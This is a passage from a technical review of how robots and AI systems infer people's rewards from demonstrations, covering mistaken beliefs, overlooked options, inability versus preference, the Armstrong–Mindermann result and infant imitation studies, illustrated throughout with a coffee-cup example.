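2. Find the rules of motion under which those actions would have been close to the best available. These are the person's apparent beliefs about the controls.
3. On a new task with an unknown reward, use these believed rules instead of the real ones to work out what the person was trying to achieve.

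The known tasks have to differ, because if they all have the same target, the robot can explain any behaviour by supposing that the person thinks every button leads there. The team also tried assuming that the person expects each action to lead to a state that some real action could produce. This helped when the person had mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere, but did not consistently help when the mix-up varied from place to place.

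In a simulated test on a seven-by-seven grid, the user had mixed up the four direction buttons. Standard inverse reinforcement learning could not recover the reward from this user's behaviour. After the robot had learned the user's beliefs from known tasks, the same algorithm recovered the reward accurately. Inferring the beliefs and the reward at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

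Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander. Each person flew five times to each of nine known landing sites without help. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The program compared 100 versions of the game's physics and found that the players' actions made more sense in a slower version of the game than in the real one.

The program used this result to help the players. For each command, it worked out where the craft would have gone next under the physics the player seemed to expect, then chose the action that would come closest to producing that movement under the real physics. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less (p < 0.0001 for both). They switched between actions more quickly, giving 84 commands a minute instead of 18, and the craft flew 30% more slowly. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game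 carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

Reddy and colleagues take this improvement as a sign that they had estimated the players' beliefs accurately. But a slower craft is easier for anyone to fly, so the help might have worked even if the players understood the physics and reacted too slowly. They also mention that people may know the real rules but plan with simpler ones because the real ones are too hard to think through. The study with people tested only the assistance, and the evidence that the method improves reward learning comes from simulated users whose mistaken beliefs the researchers created.

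The method also assumes that the person's beliefs stay fixed. This assumption is reasonable for someone who has practised and still finds the controls confusing, but a user who watches the coffee spill will probably try pushing the lever the other way next time.

According to Banerjee and colleagues, later work by Xu and Liu (2024) showed that a robot makes systematic errors in what it learns when it is wrong about how the demonstrator thinks the world works, and Rane and colleagues (2023) studied how people make such joint inferences about others.

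### Empty slots and overlooked products

Economists use the term "consideration set" for the options a shopper actually weighs. They have studied the problem of overlooked options for decades, partly because shops can sometimes record at least what was for sale.

*Demand Estimation Under Incomplete Product Availability* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2008) used data from 54 snack machines at Arizona State University that reported their stock about every four hours. When a snack runs out, its sales understate how much people want it. Sales of the remaining snacks overstate demand for them, because some buyers are settling for a second choice. This explains how *Estimation of Consumer Demand with Stock-Out Based Substitution* (Anupindi, Dada and Gupta, 1998) could find biased estimates even for drinks that rarely ran out.

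Chocolate doughnuts were out of stock between 18% and 21% of the time. A model that assumed the machines never ran out predicted that a typical full machine would sell 8.75 packets a week. Accounting for empty slots raised the prediction to 10.63. The uncorrected model also got the direction of one effect wrong. It predicted that sales of Ding Dongs, another pastry, would fall by 2.13 a week if the two best-selling pastries ran out, while the corrected model predicted a rise of 1.21. The correction raised the estimated profit lost to empty slots by 8% to 12%.

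When a snack runs out partway through a period, nobody knows exactly which sales came before the stock-out and which came after. Conlon and Mortimer estimated how the sales divided, and predicted that a full machine would sell 252 snacks a week. Discarding those periods lowered the prediction to 229, because snacks run out when demand is high.

A robot could keep a similar record of which commands its interface offered at each moment. But the record would not show which of them the person noticed, just as knowing that a snack machine was full does not tell us which snacks a buyer looked at.

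*What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) shows how to use people's choices to infer which options they considered when there is no record of this. Suppose 20% of an insurer's customers look at a rival's plan, and half of those switch, so 10% of all customers leave. If the rival cuts its price by £10, 60% of those who look might switch, so 12% of all customers leave. If the insurer raises its own price by £10 instead, the price difference is the same, so 60% of those who look will again switch. But the increase may also prompt more customers to look, perhaps 25%, and then 15% of all customers leave.

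If everyone always compared both plans, the two price changes would have the same effect. The difference between 12% and 15% therefore reveals that the number of people looking has grown by a quarter. For small price changes, the general formula is:

growth in attention = (1/sⱼ) × (∂sⱼ/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂pⱼ)

Here s₀ and sⱼ are the shares of customers who choose the current plan and rival plan j, and p₀ and pⱼ are their prices. The left-hand side is the proportional increase in the number of people looking, per unit increase in the current plan's price.

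This gives the change in attention but not its level. To find the level, the researcher has to assume, for instance, that everyone would look if the current plan became expensive enough. The result also depends on people caring equally about a pound whichever plan they spend it on, since a difference could produce the same asymmetry.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested a related model on 149 Yale students, who each made 50 choices among goods from the university bookshop. There were ten goods in all, but each screen showed only some of them, and expensive goods were more likely to appear. A negative price effect means that higher prices put people off:

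| What the researchers assumed | Estimated price effect |
|---|---|
| Students saw all ten goods every time | −0.054 |
| Students saw the goods on the screen (the truth) | −0.173 |
| Unknown, inferred from choices by two methods | −0.157 and −0.196 |

Assuming that students saw every product made them appear less than a third as sensitive to price as they were. As in the peanut example, a feature that made products easier to notice looked like one that people didn't mind. The new model estimated the students' sensitivity much more accurately without using any information about what was on the screen. But the researchers had hidden products according to the same kind of rule that the model assumes, so the test does not show that people's real inattention follows such a rule.

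They then studied 79,286 older Americans with Medicare drug insurance. Nearly 94% kept their plan from the year before, although people could have saved an average of $286 a year by switching to the cheapest one. If everyone had compared all the plans, this would mean that people disliked switching plans as much as losing $1,224. Allowing for inattention reduced that figure to $287 and made people appear to dislike risk rather than like it. Under this estimate, people considered an average of about two plans out of roughly 12.

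Nobody knows these people's true preferences, so there is no direct check like the one in the laboratory. But the two estimates lead to very different advice. The full-attention model predicts that if the government automatically moved people to cheaper plans, they would all switch back, while the other model predicts that almost everyone would stay. If the government moved only those who stood to save more than $287, they would gain an average of $479 each, after allowing for the trouble of switching.

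This approach needs something that changes how likely people are to notice an option. If a user has never seen a certain button and nothing ever draws attention to it, their behaviour contains no asymmetry to measure. A designer could light up the button on random days. If the user presses it more often when it is lit, although it does the same thing, they had probably overlooked it on some unlit days. Economists have used advertising in a similar way, but Abaluck and Adams-Prassl warn that advertising may change what people want as well as what they notice.

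### Unnoticed, misjudged or rejected

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that anyone who considers a product knows everything relevant about it. This assumption excludes people who notice an option but misunderstand it. A reward learner should distinguish these people from those who never noticed the option and those who understood it and rejected it.

Suppose the coffee user's arm has a button that holds the cup upright. Without it, the user can manage only 60 or 90 degrees. They show 60 and never press the button. If the robot considers "upright" and "spill" with equal priors and β at 5, its conclusion should depend on what the user knew:

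| What the user thought about the button | Tilts the robot should compare | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Never noticed it | 60°, 90° | 84% "upright" |
| Thought it would empty the cup | 60°, 90°, and 90° again for the button | 89% "upright" |
| Knew it would hold the cup upright | 0°, 60°, 90° | 82% "spill" |

If the user wrongly thought the button would empty the cup, the robot should score pressing it by that expected result. Leaving the button alone is then further evidence that the user didn't want a spill, which makes the robot slightly more confident in "upright" than if the user had never seen the button. Deleting every option the user didn't use would discard this evidence.

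The recording of the cup is identical in all three cases, so the robot needs other evidence to choose between them. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots could check their assumed choice set with the person. Here the robot could explain what the button does and let the user try again. A user who wants the cup upright should now press the button, whether they had overlooked it or misunderstood it, so the robot doesn't need to find out which mistake they made. A single press would make the robot 99.4% confident in "upright", even if it ignored the earlier demonstration.

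The user might press the button just because the robot mentioned it, so the explanation should not sound like a recommendation. If they understand the button and can reach it but still tilt the cup, the robot has much better reason to think they want it tilted.

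## Can behaviour alone tell inability from preference?

The likelihood formula shows that the difficulty with the unused levelling button is a general one. If the choice set contains only the demonstrated trajectory, the numerator and the normalising sum are equal:

P(ξ | θ, {ξ}) = exp(β r(ξ)) / exp(β r(ξ)) = 1

This holds for every list of weights θ, so a learner that can adjust both the choice set and the reward can explain any demonstration with any reward by assuming the person had no alternative.

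Choice sets with more than one option can also make the same demonstration fit different rewards. A tilt of 60 degrees is the best option under "upright" if the user could choose only 60 or 90, under "spill" if they could choose only 0, 20 or 60, and under "hold at 60" whatever else they could choose. If a program searches for the reward and choice set that together make the demonstration most probable, it will pick the one-option set and learn nothing about the reward. A Bayesian learner can give each choice set a prior probability, but its conclusion about the reward then depends on those priors.

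Behaviour can prove ability but only suggest inability. If the user holds the cup upright once, we know they can do it. With β at 5, someone who wanted 60 degrees and could manage all four tilts would slip to 0 or 20 on about 11% of attempts, so fifty attempts without such a slip would suggest that they can't manage those tilts. But the observer has to know β, because a steadier person (higher β) would rarely slip even if they could manage every tilt. Even if the observer knew which tilts the person could manage, the goals "upright" and "hold at 60" would still explain the behaviour equally well.

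The standard model that Rawat and Rust set out for both economics and inverse reinforcement learning specifies which actions are feasible in each state, so only the reward is left ambiguous.

### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a broader result about people who fall short of their goals for any reason. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner covers everything between what someone wants and what they do, including mistakes, biases and false beliefs. For the coffee user, it would include the tilts they cannot reach.

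The observer in their model knows how the environment works and can already predict what the person will do in every state. Even so, the person's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward, because for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner can produce the observed policy whatever reward it receives.

More data cannot help an observer that already knows the whole policy. Watching a person in many different tasks can narrow down the reward if the person always acts optimally, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this may not work if the person doesn't. They also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the robot adopts, its regret under at least one possible reward is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

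Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the explanation. They then list some explanations that are very short but useless. Applied to someone who always holds the cup at 60 degrees, these are:

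| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Holds the cup at 60° regardless |
| To do exactly what they do | Picks the best action at each moment |
| To avoid doing exactly what they do | Picks the worst action at each moment |

A program can build each of these from any correct explanation by working out the policy and adding a few fixed instructions. So none of these can be much longer than the simplest explanation, as long as the programming language can express such basic steps briefly.

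If a reward and a planner explain someone's behaviour, so do the negative of that reward and a planner that flips the reward's sign before acting. A coffee user who can manage 60 or 90 degrees might want the cup upright and pick the better option, or want a spill and pick the worse one. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so a ten-bit difference would make the shorter explanation about 1,000 times as probable. But which one is shorter can depend on the programming language, which has nothing to do with the user.

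Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results about simple explanations, but they argue without proof that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much more complex. A full account of human bias would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more briefly that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, so an observer has to get the rest from somewhere else.

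This part of the argument is open to challenge. A reasonable explanation may be complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if the demonstrator's wants and limits actually produce it. A short theory can also imply far more than the data it explains. The argument may also prove too much, because someone could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists every event, yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

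One answer is that prediction and reward learning have different purposes. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* observes that the choice between two physical theories makes no practical difference if they always make the same predictions. But a robot that acts on "upright" will behave very differently from one that acts on "spill", even if both rewards explain the recordings equally well. The objections therefore weaken the claim about complexity but don't remove the problem of opposite rewards.

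A designer can remove that problem by assuming that people pick good options rather than bad ones, but this doesn't distinguish inability from preference, because someone with only one option always picks the best one available. Favouring the simpler explanation doesn't help much with a single task either. "Can do anything and wants 60 degrees" needs no list of limits, so it may well be shorter than "wants the cup upright but can only manage 60 or 90", and a robot that accepted the shorter explanation would copy the tilt.

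Observing the user on several tasks can reverse this. If the same user also tilts bowls of soup and plates of peas by 60 degrees, one limit on the joystick is a simpler explanation than three odd preferences. This works only if the learner considers a separate preference for each kind of food and excludes catch-all rewards such as "do whatever this user does". Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions normative assumptions, and hope that a few will be enough to infer the rest from data.

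### Recovering a set of rewards

Kim and colleagues' method returns every reward that fits the declared shortfalls instead of choosing one. The aim is a set containing only rewards under which the truly best behaviour is best or nearly best.

The method's main assumption is that the declared limits don't exclude any correct reward. This holds as well for limited ability as for carelessness, because the method ignores why someone falls short. But the information about ability then comes from the declared limits rather than from behaviour.

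The recovery theorem also requires informative demonstrators. For every reward that makes the best behaviour look more than δ worse than some alternative, at least one demonstrator must provide evidence against that reward. The remaining error is then at most δ, even if nobody demonstrates anything close to the best behaviour. However, the demonstrator who provides this evidence must fall short by almost exactly the declared limit under some correct reward, so a very generous limit is safe but may not rule out any rewards.

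The set always includes a reward that values everything equally, since nobody can fall short under it. To pick a more useful reward, Kim and colleagues choose the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline known or assumed to be much worse. They suggest random behaviour if no natural baseline exists. In the coffee example, a limit of 0.7 left all three rewards in the set. Compared with a robot that picks among all four tilts at random, the user scores 0.19 lower under "upright", 0.19 higher under "spill" and 0.36 higher under "hold at 60", so the rule selects "hold at 60". If the baseline picks at random between the user's own two tilts, "upright" and "hold at 60" tie. The choice of baseline matters here as much as the choice of noise did for D-REX.

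Kim and colleagues also tested the method on a language model, using five simulated demonstrators. Each knew how to use a different arithmetic tool and called the other four incorrectly. The trained model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. A standard method averaged 32%, which is worse than the 50% expected from a reward that values both answers equally.

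### Evidence that breaks the tie

Suppose the robot has correctly inferred that the coffee user can manage only 60 or 90 degrees, and has narrowed the possible goals to two equally likely ones, "upright" and "hold at 60". Let β be 5. Several kinds of evidence could tell the two goals apart.

The designer could give the user a second device. If this device allows 20 degrees as well as 60 and 90, and the user now shows 20, the robot assigns a 91% probability to "upright". If the user still shows 60, it assigns 89% to "hold at 60". This assumes that the user wants the same thing with both devices and has learned to use the new one. Li, Cui and Sadigh recorded one person using three methods but did not infer rewards. Kim and colleagues inferred rewards, but from several simulated demonstrators rather than one person with several devices.

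Practice can work like a gradual change of device. If the user's usual tilt falls from 60 degrees to 20 over a month, they probably wanted less tilt all along, because someone who wanted 60 should get steadier at 60. This assumes that their skill has changed and their wishes haven't. Practice won't help if the joystick imposes the limit, and the trend could mislead the robot if a worsening tremor pushes the user further from their goal each week. The method in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* is the closest existing one to this idea.

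Effort can show what someone is trying to do even when they cannot do it. A user who wants the cup upright may keep pushing the joystick against its stop, while one who wants it at 60 degrees has little reason to. Suppose the first user pushes against the stop on 80% of trips and the second on 10%. If the robot initially considers both goals equally likely, it should be 89% confident in "upright" after one trip with such a push. To use this evidence, the robot has to record the joystick as well as the arm, and it has to allow for experienced users who have learned that pushing harder does nothing.

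Failed attempts can help in a similar way. Kim and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson in which failed demonstrations made the reward less ambiguous. But the coffee user would have to mark which attempts failed.

A user can compare two finished trajectories without performing either. The robot can show one video of itself carrying the cup upright and another at 60 degrees, and ask which is better. If the user chooses the upright cup, the robot becomes 97% confident in "upright". The user has to see the difference between the videos and judge the results rather than how hard the motions would be for them. In Kim and colleagues' method, the same answer would eliminate both "spill" and "hold at 60".

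According to Kim and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues (2017) learned rewards from non-experts' choices between pairs of options, and Ibarz and colleagues (2018) combined such choices with demonstrations in Atari games. Both projects show that people can teach by comparing options, but neither set out to separate a motor limit from a preference.

The robot could also ask a direct question, as Freedman and colleagues suggest, but the wording matters. If it asks "Could you have held the cup level?" and the user says no, it learns only about the choice set, so "upright" and "hold at 60" remain tied. Asking "Did you want the cup level?" could break the tie.

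Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons not to treat such answers as final. They cite studies in which people described their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Those studies concerned attitudes and gambles. A question about a cup of coffee is much simpler, so the answer is probably more reliable, though a user can still misjudge their own abilities.

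### How infants respond to a demonstrator's limits

People routinely infer what others want from their actions, and several experiments have tested whether infants take a demonstrator's limits into account. In 1988, Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who lit a lamp by touching it with the forehead. A week later, 8 of 12 infants tried to do the same, although using a hand would have been easier.

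Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) then varied the adult's options. The adult either had both hands free or pretended to be cold and used both hands to hold a blanket closed. An adult who uses their head when their hands are free has passed up an easier option, so the head may have some advantage. Using the head reveals much less when the hands are occupied, because the easier option is unavailable. The infants copied the head touch far more often when the adult's hands were free.

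Other teams have since repeated the experiment. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012) and *Beyond rational imitation* (Király, Csibra and Gergely) found a similar difference, but *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) found none. The table shows the share of infants who copied the head touch.

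| | Hands free | Hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely, Bekkering and Király | 69% | 21% |
| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 71% | 29% |
| Beisert and colleagues, blanket already familiar | – | 73% |
| Király and colleagues, adult addressed the infant | 65% | 24% |
| Heimann and colleagues | 46% | 46% |

Beisert and colleagues suspected that the blanket was distracting the infants. In one new condition, the adult wore it throughout a five-minute warm-up and played ball without using their hands. This should have made the adult's limitation clearer, but 11 of 15 infants copied the head touch, compared with 4 of 14 when the blanket was new to them. In another condition, the adult's hands were free but two boxes with red smiley faces stood on the table. Copying fell to 53%, a rate that did not differ significantly from either original condition.

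Paulus and colleagues (2011) proposed that infants copy movements that match what their own bodies do. Infants put their hands on the table for balance when they lean forward, and the adult's hands were on the table only in the hands-free condition. In Paulus and colleagues' experiment, infants also copied often when the adult's hands rested on two balls on the table. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, respond that those results have other explanations. Beisert and colleagues add that matching posture cannot explain their familiar-blanket result, because the adult's hands were under the blanket.

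Heimann and colleagues tested 63 infants in a laboratory, at home or at day care. The adult demonstrators neither shivered nor said they were cold, so the infants may not have understood why a blanket covered the adults' hands. However, Heimann and colleagues note that an earlier study found the original effect in 12-month-olds without any spoken explanation, when the experimenter's hands were tied to the table. Infants may recognise a physical restraint more easily than a blanket.

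Two of the original researchers, Gergely and Király, have since revised their explanation. With Csibra, they concede that the first version could not be proved wrong, because both copying and not copying counted as signs of rational inference. They now propose that infants treat a demonstration as a lesson when the adult makes eye contact and speaks to them, and then learn the odd method unless the adult's circumstances explain it. As this predicts, the difference between the conditions was much smaller when the adult did not address the infant.

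Several laboratories have found the difference, so it is probably real under some conditions. But the familiar-blanket result is hard to reconcile with the idea that infants work out what the adult could have done, so the experiments are weak evidence that 14-month-olds solve the reward learner's problem.

### Inferring cost and desire together

Evidence from older children and adults supports a more general theory. Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people expect others to weigh the rewards of an action against its costs. An observer can then reason backwards from someone's choices to what they like and what they find difficult:

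P(rewards, costs | action) ∝ P(action | rewards, costs) × P(rewards, costs)

Suppose someone takes a ginger biscuit from the table instead of a chocolate one from across the room. They may prefer ginger, or walking may be too much trouble. Suppose also that they like one biscuit half a point more than the other, and that walking subtracts either zero or one point. All combinations are equally likely, and β is 5. Later, both biscuits are on the table and the person takes the chocolate one.

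| What the observer has seen | Prefers chocolate | Finds walking costly |
|---|---|---|
| Takes ginger when chocolate is across the room | 34% | 66% |
| Also takes chocolate when both are within reach | 86% | 87% |

The second choice involves no walking, but it also changes what the observer believes about walking, because if the person likes chocolate, something must have stopped them from fetching it before.

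Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2015), in *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action*, tested this kind of reasoning in five- and six-year-olds. Children who knew what two characters liked could infer from the characters' choices which was more competent, and children who knew how competent the characters were could infer what they liked. Another paper titled *The naïve utility calculus* turns the theory into a Bayesian model that infers both costs and rewards from characters' routes, and compares its inferences with human judgements.

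These observers succeed because they add assumptions that do not come from the choices alone. In the biscuit example, the observer assumes that moving the plate changes how hard the chocolate is to reach but not how much the person likes it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and what mistakes others make. This agreement has limits, though. In a 1984 study by Miller, which Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour.
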